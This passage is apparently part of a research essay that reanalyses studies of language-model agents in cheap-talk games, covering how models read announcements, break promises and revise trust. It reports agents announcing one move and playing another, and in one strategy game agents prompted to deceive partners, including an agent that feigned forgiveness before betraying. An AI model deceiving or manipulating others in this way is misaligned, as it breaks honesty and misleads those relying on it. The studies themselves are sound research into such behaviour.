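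They use the same idea to explain why Llama did worse when it spoke last, arguing that it had heard more announcements by then and trusted them too much. But every agent saw all the announcements before it ordered. An agent's place in the speaking sequence affects only which announcements it hears before making its own, and whether the others hear its announcement before making theirs.

According to one ICML abstract, minority models that speak later lose more, but in another, Shi and colleagues claim only that the gap does not narrow. For Llama, the gap grew from 1.55 to 2.45 among GPT agents and from 2.60 to 2.77 among Claude agents. Both abstracts include gaps of up to 5.00 points, the largest the Diner's Dilemma allows, but the largest average gap in the paper's results for this game is 4.49.

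### What Llama heard and what it ordered

The uniform Llama groups are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Llama agents announced "expensive" and then ordered cheap in at least 97% of cases, so each agent heard four others announce "expensive" in nearly every round. An agent that followed announcements would have ordered expensive. In Round 0, the agents already broke 96% of their announcements and ordered cheap 96% of the time. They also gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the minimum, even though each earned more than any agent in a GPT or Claude group.

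The mixed groups raise a second difficulty. GPT and Claude almost always ordered expensive when a lone Llama spoke first, so any announcement they broke must have been "cheap". The GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements and the Claude agents 14%, which means the GPT agents announced "cheap" far more often. If Llama ordered cheap because it trusted those announcements, it should have done so much more often among the GPT agents, but it ordered cheap in 31% of rounds with them and 52% with the Claude agents.

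Compliance, the measure Shi and colleagues use to compare readings, does not support their case either. In the groups where Llama spoke first, Claude scored as more compliant, with its orders matching Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements only 55% of the time. Because Claude always ordered the expensive option, the 80% shows only that Llama announced "expensive" in about four rounds out of five.

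The compliance figures are more useful in combination with the orders. Let *a* be the share of the majority's announcements that were "cheap", *c* the share of Llama's orders that were cheap, and *x* the share of cases in which both were cheap. Both were expensive in 1 − *a* − *c* + *x* of cases, so

compliance = 1 − *a* − *c* + 2*x*

For Llama among the Claude agents, 0.55 = 1 − 0.14 − 0.52 + 2*x*, so *x* = 0.105. Llama therefore ordered cheap 75% of the time (0.105/0.14) when a Claude agent had announced "cheap", and 48% of the time when one had announced "expensive". The next table gives the results for Llama speaking first in mixed groups and for the uniform Llama groups. These results come from rounded figures and could be off by several points.

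| Other four agents | Their announcements of "cheap" | Llama orders cheap after "cheap" | Llama orders cheap after "expensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 79% | 39% | about 0% |
| Claude | 14% | 75% | 48% |
| Llama | under 3% | too few cases | about 99% |

In both mixed groups, Llama ordered cheap more often after "cheap" than after "expensive". This is the best evidence in the paper that Llama responds to announcements. But the same pattern could appear even if Llama ignored them, for instance if the other agents announced "cheap" mainly in the early rounds and Llama also ordered cheap mainly in those rounds.

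Llama's reaction to the same word also varied with the group. After an announcement of "expensive", it almost never ordered cheap among GPT agents, but did so about half the time among Claude agents and nearly always among other Llamas. If Llama was reading the announcements at all, its interpretation depended heavily on the speakers or their earlier actions. Its trust scores don't suggest that it considered announcements binding. It gave the GPT agents an average of 1.21 over the first five rounds and 1.77 over the last five. Llama wrote these scores after seeing how each round turned out, so they are weak evidence of what it expected in Round 0.

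### A default action for each model

A simpler explanation is that each model has a default action in each game. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama tends to order the cheap meal, while GPT and Claude tend to order the expensive one. A Llama agent placed among four GPT agents would then lose from the first round even if every agent ignored the announcements.

Default actions explain why the Llama groups ordered the cheap dish after hearing "expensive" and the GPT groups ordered the expensive dish after hearing "cheap". They also explain why Llama earned less than GPT and Claude, and why there was no gap in earnings between those two. For GPT and Claude, the default order is also the payoff-maximising one, because the expensive dish always gives the higher payoff.

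A fixed default cannot explain why Llama ordered the cheap dish 99% of the time among other Llamas but 31% to 58% of the time when it was the only Llama in the group, or why it ordered cheap more often after a "cheap" announcement. Llama may start with the cheap dish and partly give it up after seeing others order expensive. In that case it would be responding to its partners' orders, and not necessarily to their announcements.

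Neither explanation accounts for the lone GPT agent that spoke first among four Llamas and ordered cheap in 66% of rounds. The Llamas mostly announced "expensive", so it was not following them, and GPT ordered expensive in nearly all the other groups. It may have been reciprocating the Llamas' cheap orders. But then it is unclear why another lone GPT agent, which spoke last, never ordered cheap when the Llamas in its group did so almost as often as those in the first.

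Shi and colleagues did not run any games without announcements, which would have measured the models' default actions. They argue that the gaps must come from different interpretations because the gaps appear in Round 0, before the models have learned anything. But default actions would also produce a gap in Round 0. The paper's detailed results for mixed groups are averages over all ten rounds, so readers cannot tell from them how large the gap was in Round 0.

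### Models that differ without any messages

Models can play and score differently even when there are no announcements to interpret. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players exchanged no messages. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got 0. In most tournaments the models also faced ten classic programs, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The prompt gave each model the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after each round.

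Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, player types that had scored well received more places in the next one, and those that had scored badly received fewer. Language models made almost 32,000 decisions across the seven tournaments. The table shows how often the newer models cooperated in four of the tournaments.

| Tournament | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
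| 10% chance of ending each round | 85.2% | 87.6% | not entered |
| 25% chance | 76.8% | 87.1% | not entered |
| 75% chance | 2.2% | 95.7% | not entered |
| 10% chance, mostly language models | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini behaved similarly in long matches but almost opposite to each other in short ones. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have cooperated in roughly 94% or more of its opening moves, and Gemini in no more than about 3%. These figures are close to a direct measurement of what each model does in Round 0 when nobody has said anything. GPT-4o-mini was gone from the tournament by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 by the fifth.

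Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated a "strategic fingerprint" for each model, made up of the probabilities that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, Gemini cooperated again in only about 3% of cases after cooperating with an opponent who defected. OpenAI's models did so in 16% to 47% of cases, depending on the tournament, and Claude in about 63%.

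An agent with Claude 3 Haiku's fingerprint would often look trusting in a game with announcements because it would cooperate more often than not even after its partner defected. If the partner defected, announced cooperation again and the agent then cooperated, an observer might conclude that the agent had believed the announcement, when it would probably have cooperated anyway. A similar tendency could explain why Llama ordered cheap while its partners kept ordering expensive.

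The fingerprints probably don't apply to all of a company's models. The Decoder points out that the models were small and in some cases old, so newer ones may behave differently. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the tournament, yet Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever ordered the cheap dish in the Diner's Dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase. Small differences in cooperation may therefore reflect which opponents a model happened to face, but the difference between 2.2% and 95.7% is too large to explain that way.

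### Gaps in the other games

Shi and colleagues limit their explanation to certain games. They expect large payoff gaps when agents that follow an announcement directly transfer payoff to agents that ignore it, as when diners split a bill. They describe the gaps as moderate in public goods (up to 0.45) and minimal in Weakest Link, the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol (less than 0.40). Their detailed results match this description for public goods and Weakest Link, but gaps reached 0.62 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The largest gap in the study was in El Farol, where a lone Claude agent that spoke last earned 8.51 more than the four Llama agents it played with.

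In El Farol, five agents each choose whether to go to a bar or stay at home. An agent that stays at home gets 0, and one that goes gets 10 if at most two agents go and −5 if more do. Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. A lone Claude agent could therefore go to an almost empty bar, and it earned 7.40 on average when it spoke first and 8.55 when it spoke last. The Llamas lost nothing, because an agent at home gets 0 whatever the others do.

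The fishing game is similar. Llama agents caught about two fish each, so four of them left room for seven more before the lake would collapse. A lone GPT agent that spoke last took advantage of this and earned 3.83. The Llama agents earned 1.98, barely less than the 2.05 they earned in all-Llama groups. In both games, the earnings gap arises because Llama usually makes a modest choice, and it does not show that any agent misread an announcement.

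El Farol is a better game than the Diner's Dilemma for comparing how models read announcements, because the best action in El Farol depends on what the others will do. A lone Claude agent among Llama agents complied, by going to the bar, in 74% of rounds when it spoke first and 86% when it spoke last. A lone GPT agent in the same position went in only 14% and 33%. High compliance is a sign of disbelief here, because the Llamas announced "go" and an agent that believed them would have stayed away.

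Claude therefore acted mostly as if it disbelieved the Llamas, and GPT mostly as if it believed them. Yet over the last five rounds both gave the Llamas trust scores close to 1. An agent that was sure the Llamas were lying should have expected an empty bar and gone. GPT may have concluded only that it couldn't tell what they would do. Going is worthwhile on average if the probability that at most one Llama goes is above 1/3, so GPT needed only moderate confidence that the Llamas would break their word to justify going. GPT doesn't avoid the bar in general, since groups made up entirely of GPT agents overcrowded it often enough to lose an average of 0.88 per round.

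This contrast is better evidence of different readings than the gap in the Diner's Dilemma, though averages over ten rounds mix the agents' initial readings with what they learned later. GPT and Claude also differ here, although Shi and colleagues group them together as models that treat announcements as cheap talk.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude acted more as though it believed the announcements. In Round 0, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but nobody did in any of the 20 Claude groups or the 20 Llama groups, so every agent got −5. A payoff-maximiser stays out only if it is more than 5/6 sure that somebody else will volunteer, so these agents acted as though they trusted at least one of the others to do what it had announced. If so, Claude and Llama read the announcements alike in this game, but they may instead just default to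 not volunteering. The GPT agents averaged −0.12 in the same round, so at least one agent in each group usually volunteered.

### The gap that reverses

Shi and colleagues report that when two Llamas played the Diner's Dilemma with three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38, which was 2.85 more than the GPT agents. This contradicts their claim that Llama loses to GPT, but they don't discuss it in the main text. The reported payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish 90% of the time and the Llamas 33%. With only one Llama in the group, the GPT agents ordered it in at most 9% of rounds.

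The labels for the groups with two minority agents may contain an error. In El Farol, two Llamas among three Claude agents supposedly earned 6.95, which was 6.99 more than the Claude agents. Two Claude agents among three Llamas earned 7.00, which was 6.98 more than the Llamas. Such similar results would be a remarkable coincidence, because a lone Llama among Claude agents earned slightly less than zero.

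If the 4.38 really belongs to two GPT agents among three Llamas, the Llamas ordered cheap 90% of the time and the GPT agents 33%, which would fit the other results. Swapping only the two payoffs would not work, because no combination of orders could produce them. Two Llamas among three Claude agents earned 2.70 less than their partners, as expected from the groups with a single Llama. Until someone settles the matter by checking the game records, the groups with two minority agents are poor evidence for or against either explanation.

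### The same words for every model

In all of these mixed groups, the agents wrote the announcements during play, so the three models never responded to identical messages. Lorè and colleagues, by contrast, gave four small models the same friendly and selfish sentences described earlier. Averaged over the four games, the combined effect of the wording and the partner's last action on expected switching was 3.4 points in Qwen, 16.3 in Granite, 18.1 in Gemma and 20.3 in Falcon.

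The games and rounds in which the wording mattered also differed by model. Falcon, Gemma and Granite responded to the combination of message and history in all four games, while Qwen showed no clear response in Snowdrift. Gemma and Granite reacted most strongly in the early rounds, and Falcon in the middle of the game.

Lorè and colleagues' results show that the same pair of sentences can affect one model much more than another. However, the earlier rounds differed between models, because the researchers inserted the sentences into games that each model had already played. The study is also not a replication of *When Agents Lie*. Its models are much smaller and older, both players in each pair ran on the same model, and expected switching does not show whether a model believed its partner.

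## Do models revise their reading after promises are broken?

Finding out whether a model learns during play requires tracking how much the agent believes the other players' announcements, what it announces itself, and how it acts from round to round. These need not change together, since an agent may stop believing its partners but carry on as before, or change its actions for reasons unrelated to belief.

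### How far one lie should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives a standard for learning from kept and broken announcements. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker keeps her word at a fixed but unknown rate. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* can describe his uncertainty about that rate, and the probability he assigns to her keeping her next announcement is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each announcement she keeps adds 1 to *a*, and each one she breaks adds 1 to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent his initial belief, as if he had already seen that many kept and broken announcements.

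Two listeners can start with the same credence of 0.8 that an announcement will be kept, yet revise it by different amounts. After one broken announcement, a settled listener with a Beta(8, 2) distribution drops to 8/11, or 0.73, while a tentative listener with a Beta(1.6, 0.4) distribution drops to 1.6/3, or 0.53. In the four-player stag hunt, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the credence in each of the other three players is above about 0.67. If both listeners judge all three players by that one broken announcement, only the tentative listener switches to hare. Since both hunted stag in Round 0, first-round behaviour reflects a listener's starting credence but doesn't show how quickly the listener will revise it.

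A listener may instead keep a separate tally for each speaker. Suppose one player lies in every round and the other two keep their word. After the first lie, the tentative listener puts the chance that the liar will keep his word next time at 0.53, and the chance for each of the others at 0.87. The chance of a full hunt is 0.53 × 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.40, which is still above the required 0.3. He switches to hare only after the third lie. The settled listener still puts the chance of a full hunt at 0.42 after four lies, so he hunts stag throughout a five-round game and gets nothing each time. He updates correctly given his assumption that everyone keeps their word at some steady rate, but a listener who suspected that some players always lie would give up sooner.

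### A scripted liar in the stag hunt

El Mir and colleagues put a liar of this kind into their stag hunt by replacing one of the four agents in each game with a short script. The script broadcast "stag" and hunted hare in every round, whatever the others did. The remaining agents ran on three of four models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Every agent saw all four messages before acting and, from the second round on, a full history of messages, actions and payoffs. The researchers ran 20 five-round games in each condition. The table shows how often the honest agents, meaning those the script did not control, hunted stag.

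| Condition | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar who breaks its word half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

El Mir and colleagues write that about half of the honest agents kept cooperating after a single liar betrayed them. But their 50% figure includes Round 0, before the agents had seen a lie. The average for the next four rounds is 38%.

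Hardly any of the models behaved close to that average. After the first lie, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 32 cases, while Llama did so in 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15. With a constant liar in the group, stag always yields 0 and hare always yields 3, so a model's average payoff shows how often it hunted hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 per round, which means they hunted hare 81% of the time, or in practically every round after the first. Llama and Qwen averaged 0.45, which means they hunted hare 15% of the time.

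A listener who keeps a separate tally for each speaker could behave like Mixtral only if his initial belief were very weak. If he starts at 0.8 and switches after one lie, *a* and *b* must add up to less than about 0.8, so his initial belief carries less weight than a single observed announcement. Mixtral may instead have generalized from the liar to every player, or expected a player who lies once to keep lying. Llama and Qwen behaved more like the settled listener, though they may simply have ignored the history.

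El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with other groups of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched for good in all 17 cases and GPT-4o in all 27. But GPT-4o had already hunted hare in Round 0 in 12 of its cases, so not all of its distrust was a response to a lie. In further games with five or six players, GPT-4o switched for good in only 10 of 27 cases, and Claude did so in 8 of 14 cases in groups of six. A payoff-maximiser should give up more readily in a larger group, which requires more confidence in each player. Mixtral and Qwen were more consistent across groups of two to six. Mixtral switched for good in all 68 cases and Qwen in none of 70.

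Switching to hare was the right response to the constant liar but a poor response to the partner that broke its word half the time. If the three honest agents had all kept hunting stag with that partner, they would have earned 5 per round on average. They actually earned 2.37, less than the 3 they would have earned by always hunting hare.

### Distrust of the liar or of everyone

In the second round of one game, Mixtral wrote that Agent 2 had said "stag" but hunted hare and would probably do so again, while the other players had all signalled commitment. It chose hare because a stag hunt needs all four players. Taken at face value, this explanation shows distrust of Agent 2 alone. But an agent that distrusted everybody would also have hunted hare, so actions in this game cannot show whether an agent distrusts one player or all of them.

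Mixtral always played as Agent 1, and its text shows that it had just broadcast "commit". It had kept the same announcement even though its expectations and action had changed. The other agents would then have seen Mixtral break its word too, so a single liar can give honest agents good reason to distrust one another. El Mir and colleagues do not report how often agents kept broadcasting cooperative words after switching to hare.

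Detecting betrayal was a theme in 88% to 92% of the reasoning texts from Mixtral and Claude, and in 16% to 21% of those from Qwen and Llama. These figures cover all the experiments, including games without a liar, so they do not measure how often a model noticed a lie.

The models also split in one set of games without a liar, which suggests that the split is not specific to broken announcements. El Mir and colleagues arranged the agents in a ring and told each one that it could see only its two neighbours' messages. Llama then hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral only 7% and DeepSeek 8%. When the software hid the same messages without telling the agents, they all hunted stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about the hidden messages worry about what the unseen players intend. The prompt may have caused this worry, because it included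 an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. Mixtral and DeepSeek may take the safe option whenever they have reason to doubt the other players, whether or not anyone has lied.

The researchers also combined a liar with limits on who sees whose messages. In a star, the agent at the hub sees every message and the rest see only the hub's. Honest agents hunted stag 24% of the time in a star without a liar, 28% with a liar at the edge and 13% with a liar at the hub. A liar at the edge therefore did no visible damage beyond that of the star itself, although El Mir and colleagues describe the damage from the liar and the damage from the limits as multiplying each other.

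### Choices that the software reversed

A game in which a hunt can succeed without the liar would be a better test of whether distrust spreads to other players. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game. In its main setting, five players choose between stag and hare. Stag pays 4 if at least three players choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 2. If an agent thinks each of the other four is equally likely to choose stag, and treats their choices as independent, it should choose stag when that probability is above 0.39. If it is certain that one of them will choose hare, the threshold rises to 0.50 for each of the remaining three. If it is certain that two will, the threshold is 0.71 for each of the remaining two. An agent can therefore keep cooperating if it distrusts only the players who lied, but not if it distrusts everyone.

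All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 or Llama 3.1 8B. They chose in a fixed order, and each choice went straight into a public record with a one-sentence justification. Each agent saw the choices already made in that round and the full record of earlier rounds. At the start of a game, the software picked some agents at random, then reversed every choice they made. It had the model write a new justification for each reversed choice and used the reversed choices to calculate payoffs.

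This design has no broken announcements. If an agent chooses stag and the software changes it to hare, the others read "hare", and hare counts as the agent's move. They can learn only that this player tends to hunt hare. The experiment can show how agents respond to partners who don't cooperate, but not to partners who break their word.

The agents responded mildly to the reversals. When the software reversed the choice of one player in five, enough players had originally chosen stag for the hunt to succeed in 97% of rounds, and 97% of hunts succeeded. When it reversed the choices of four in five, the original choices would have been enough in 78% of rounds, but only 12% of hunts succeeded. Most of the drop in success therefore came directly from the reversals, not from the agents' reaction to them.

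Liu and colleagues give round-by-round success rates as numbers only for a smaller set of games with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In these games, 61% of hunts succeeded in the first round, 65% in the second, 71% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Some games ended after one or two rounds, so the later figures come from a different mix of games and the rise may not reflect learning. Still, the rates don't show the sudden drop that El Mir and colleagues found. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, whereas El Mir and colleagues told them to maximise their own score.

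Liu and colleagues compared honest agents' choices with three simple rules to find out what information the agents used. A rule based only on the share of stag choices so far in the current round matched 82.9% of the choices. Adding earlier rounds raised the match to 84.6%, and giving each speaker a separate weight raised it to 85.0%. For GPT-5.2, the three figures were 90.1%, 95.4% and 95.7%. Earlier rounds helped predict GPT-5.2's choices, but the records of individual players added almost nothing.

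This doesn't show that the agents distrusted everyone alike. The third rule weights each speaker by how often its choice matched the group's result, so even a player who hunted stag lost weight when the hunt failed. Liu and colleagues also caution that their analysis does not identify what the agents believed or whom they trusted.

### GPT-4 after one defection

The best-known result about unforgiving models comes from a game in which players made no announcements. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. It behaved much the same way when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order or gave the game a different cover story.

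GPT-4 may have stopped expecting the program to cooperate after one defection, or it may have kept defecting because that earned more points. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, while defecting against a cooperator gave 10. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, when cooperating would have earned it 72. The more confident it was that the program would keep cooperating, the more it could expect to gain from defecting. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round.

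After a defection, GPT-4 started to cooperate again when the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes. Its response therefore depended on whether the prompt gave it reason to read the defection as a mistake.

Akata and colleagues also found a case in which GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves correctly but didn't act on those predictions. In their version of the Battle of the Sexes, a match gave 10 points to the player whose favourite it was and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gave both players nothing. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options. When asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 was right from the fifth round on. By default, though, it chose its own favourite every time and averaged 5 points per round, when following the pattern would have averaged 8.5. When the researchers asked it to make a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate too.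 A model's failure to change its actions is therefore weak evidence that its expectations haven't changed.

Later models vary in how they respond to betrayal. In the tournaments without messages described earlier, Gemini rarely cooperated again with an opponent who had just defected, while Claude 3 Haiku did so more than half the time. In the stag hunt with a liar, Mixtral never went back to hunting stag, but Qwen usually did. The games differ too much to show whether newer models are more forgiving than GPT-4 was. In the stag hunt, for instance, hunting hare is the correct choice when the other player always lies.

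### Deals and betrayals in a longer game

The game in *Cooperate to Compete* is closer to real negotiation than a single message followed by a single action. Four players fight over a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation with an opponent and make a deal, such as a promise to send troops or not to attack. Nothing enforces the deals. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so they may not notice every betrayal. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

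Across 162 games, agents with the standard prompt kept 70.6% of the promises in their deals. When the prompt told an agent to use deception where necessary, the share fell to 62.2%. GPT-5.2, which judged the conversations, classified the agent as deceiving its partner in 83% of negotiations, up from 21%. The agent still reached a deal in 93.8% of its negotiations, compared with 93.9% before, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%.

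These results do not show that the other agents failed to learn. The deceptive agent broke only about eight more promises in a hundred, so its partners had few additional betrayals to learn from, and some of its deception consisted of hiding plans that they could not see. Because deals were not binding, a partner that no longer trusted the deceptive agent could also still agree to a deal and then ignore it. A better test would be whether, after a betrayal, partners became less likely to leave a border undefended or to send troops, but the study does not report this.

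An agent can renew an alliance without trusting its partner again. In one game, the player Blue betrayed its alliance with another player, Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, re-formed the alliance and used Blue's support, then betrayed Blue and won on turn 17. Yellow's private notes revealed the pretense, but anyone who saw only the messages would have concluded that Yellow trusted Blue again.

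The researchers also told some agents to pick one partner and return to it every turn. These agents kept 77.0% of their promises and deceived their partners in only 7.4% of negotiations. *Cooperate to Compete* attributes the greater reliability to repeated dealings with the same partner. The prompt's wording could also explain it, because telling an agent to stay with its "alliance partner" regardless of circumstances sounds like telling it to be loyal.

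### Stated trust and actions

These studies measured different parts of what might change after a broken promise.

| Work | Credence in others | Own announcements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Mir and colleagues | Reasoning texts only | Recorded, but no rates by round | Reported by round |
| Liu and colleagues | Not measured | Not separate from actions | Original and reversed choices |
| Akata and colleagues | Predictions in one game | No messages | Recorded by round |
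| *Cooperate to Compete* | Not measured | Deals and deception | Share of promises kept |
| Shi and colleagues | Trust scores from 1 to 5 | Broken announcements by round | Partly recoverable from payoffs |

Only Shi and colleagues tracked all three over time, though the trust scores are the models' own ratings, not probabilities. In the Diner's Dilemma, the scores did not match the agents' actions. After Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 6%, its average trust in the other Claude agents rose from 1.00 to 2.92, but its orders stayed the same. This is reasonable, because an agent that honestly announces it will order the expensive dish gives its partners no reason to order the cheap one. The Llama agents kept ordering the cheap dish although they hardly trusted one another.

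Shi and colleagues report that when Claude and GPT played this game together, all the agents announced their orders truthfully by Round 3, and trust rose to about 4. This cannot be true of the groups in which one Claude agent spoke first among four GPT agents. The GPT agents in those groups broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds, and the figure could not have exceeded 30% if they had stopped by Round 3. The description better fits the groups with a single GPT agent. When that agent spoke first, the Claude agents' average trust in it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five, with no change in what anyone ordered.

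In the public goods game, Claude's trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as its contributions grew. Llama's average contribution, inferred from its payoffs, fell from about 2.0 tokens in Round 0 to 0.4 in Round 9, although its rate of broken announcements hardly changed. Tracking only the rate of broken announcements can therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

The Volunteer's Dilemma is more informative about credences. In Round 0, the Claude and Llama agents all stayed out and got −5 each, apparently because they relied on one another's offers to volunteer. In the next round, the average payoff was 0.07 in the Llama groups and −0.52 in the Claude groups. Those averages are possible only if somebody volunteered in at least 18 of the 20 Llama groups and 16 of the 20 Claude groups. The agents acted as though they no longer relied on the others' promises, and the average trust score over the whole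 game was low, at about 1.7 for both models.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that agents revise their beliefs after announcements are broken, but agents that simply switched actions after a bad result would produce the same turnaround. The change also lasted longer in Llama than in Claude. The Llama groups' average payoff stayed at or above −0.09 afterward, while the Claude groups averaged −2.21 in Round 5, which means that once again no agent volunteered in at least 9 of the 20 groups.

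## How can a built-in reading be told from a strategy learned in play?

Round 0 seems to offer a way around this ambiguity, because nothing an agent does there can be a reaction to an earlier result. Shi and colleagues rely on this when they attribute the payoff gaps in their mixed groups to the way models interpret announcements, and not to a learned strategy. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

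1. The models behave differently in Round 0, before they have seen any outcome.
2. A difference that exists before any outcome cannot have come from play.
3. It is a difference in how the models read announcements.
4. It lasts for all ten rounds, so play does not correct it.

### From Round 0 to a built-in reading

Uniform groups clearly behaved differently from one another in Round 0. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents ordered the cheap dish 96% of the time, while GPT and Claude agents never did. In Weakest Link, every Claude agent chose the maximum effort and earned 5, while GPT agents earned an average of 0.38. These differences cannot have come from play, since the agents had no history to learn from in Round 0.

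It is harder to show that the differences lie in how agents read messages, because an agent's action also depends on other things, such as its default action. That default probably explains why the Llama groups ordered the cheap dish after hearing "expensive".

An agent's choice also depends on how much it cares about the other players. A diner who orders the cheap dish gives up 3.8 points, and the other four gain 4.8 points in total. An agent that values a point for someone else at more than about 0.79 (3.8/4.8) of a point for itself will order the cheap dish whatever it expects the others to do. The prompt told agents to maximise their own outcome, but training may have made some models more inclined towards fairness than others.

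The prompt may also have influenced the agents by asking separately about the planned action and the planned announcement, which hints that the two can differ. All the models received these questions, so the wording alone cannot explain why they behaved differently, but some models may have been influenced by the hint and others not. Rerunning the games with a single question about the agent's plan would show how much the separate questions affect behavior.

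Agents in a mixed group also received different messages in Round 0. A Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents received four Claude messages, while each Claude agent received three from Claude and one from Llama. Two models that interpret messages the same way could therefore act differently.

The claim that play does not correct the difference has weaker support. The ten-round averages that Shi and colleagues cite could hide a gap that started large and then shrank. The agents also had little to learn from, because they carried forward only their trust scores and short comments, and no separate record of their payoffs.

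Even these notes appeared only in the planning prompt, not when the agent chose its action. A Llama agent that had rated every partner 1 out of 5 could therefore see four friendly promises to order "cheap" with no reminder that the speakers had lied before, unless its plan mentioned it. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, where agents saw the full history, two of the four models changed their behavior after a single lie.

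### Games in which actions reveal credence

An agent's actions can reveal its credence in announcements only in some games. They cannot when one action is dominant, as in the Diner's Dilemma, because a selfish agent takes that action whether it believes every announcement or none. The same is true of Shi and colleagues' public goods game, where a player loses 0.7 for each token it contributes, whatever the others do. If two agents act differently in these games, something other than credence must explain it.

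In the four-player stag hunt, by contrast, the better action changes once *q*, the credence in each other player, passes about 0.67. In El Farol, the Volunteer's Dilemma, Weakest Link and the fishing game, the better action also depends on what the others are likely to do, so differences in those games are more informative than those in the Diner's Dilemma.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) make a similar point about a guessing game. Players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to a fixed multiple of the average. With more than two players, no choice is dominant, so players have to form beliefs about how the others will play. People have little experience of how language models play such games, so Barak and Costa-Gomes study people's beliefs as well as their choices.

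A single choice in the stag hunt shows only whether the agent's credence is above or below the threshold. Varying the payoff for hare narrows the estimate. If a selfish agent with no default action hunts stag when hare pays 4 but not when it pays 6, then *q*³ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *q* between about 0.74 and 0.84. An agent that still hunts stag when hare pays 11 is not choosing on the basis of its credence, because even a successful hunt pays only 10.

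Generosity complicates the estimate. If the other three players hunt stag, an agent that joins them gives each of them 10 points. If it values their points at half its own, a successful hunt is worth 25 to it instead of 10, and the threshold for *q* falls from 0.67 to 0.49. A generous agent with a credence of 0.55 will then hunt stag, while a selfish agent with a credence of 0.65 will hunt hare, even though the selfish agent is more trusting. Experimenters could measure generosity separately by having the model divide points among players in a task where it doesn't have to predict what they will do.

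Repetition can also lower the threshold, because an agent may hunt stag in Round 0 to encourage the others to hunt it later. Telling the agent that it will play only one round removes this motive.

### Changing what the agent hears

Experimenters can test a reading most directly by writing the announcements themselves and assigning them at random, while keeping the model, the game and the instructions the same. If an agent's action in Round 0 varies with the assigned announcements, the announcements caused the change. If two models respond differently to identical announcements, the announcements cannot explain the difference. The study of one-shot games described earlier came close to this design by giving each model many combinations of the others' announcements, but its main results concern whether the model did what it had announced.

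The experimenters can check whether the agent is just copying a word by having one of the three speakers announce "hare". An agent that believes the announcements should then hunt hare, because catching a stag takes everyone, while one that copies the most common word will still hunt stag.

A control condition without messages measures each model's default action. If two models differ as much without messages as with them, the difference need not come from how they interpret messages. Only the messages should change between the two conditions, but in the comparisons by Madmoun and Lahlou and by Lorè and colleagues, the instructions changed too. Experimenters could keep the instructions the same and tell the agent that a technical fault had deleted the messages, so that the silence would not look like a choice by the other players.

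Lorè and colleagues replayed games with the history fixed and swapped the latest message or the label showing who wrote it. If an agent responds differently to the same words under a new label, its reading depends on the speaker. But their measure, expected switching, compares neighbouring rounds, so it cannot describe Round 0 alone. Replaying Round 0 and recording the probability of each action would show how a model responds to a message before it has seen any outcome.

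### Do models act on their beliefs?

Experimenters can also ask an agent for its credences before it acts. If agents answered differently after the same announcement in Round 0, that would suggest different built-in readings, while changes in later rounds would suggest learning. But asking may change what the agent does. GPT-4 began to follow its partner's alternating pattern only when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the next move.

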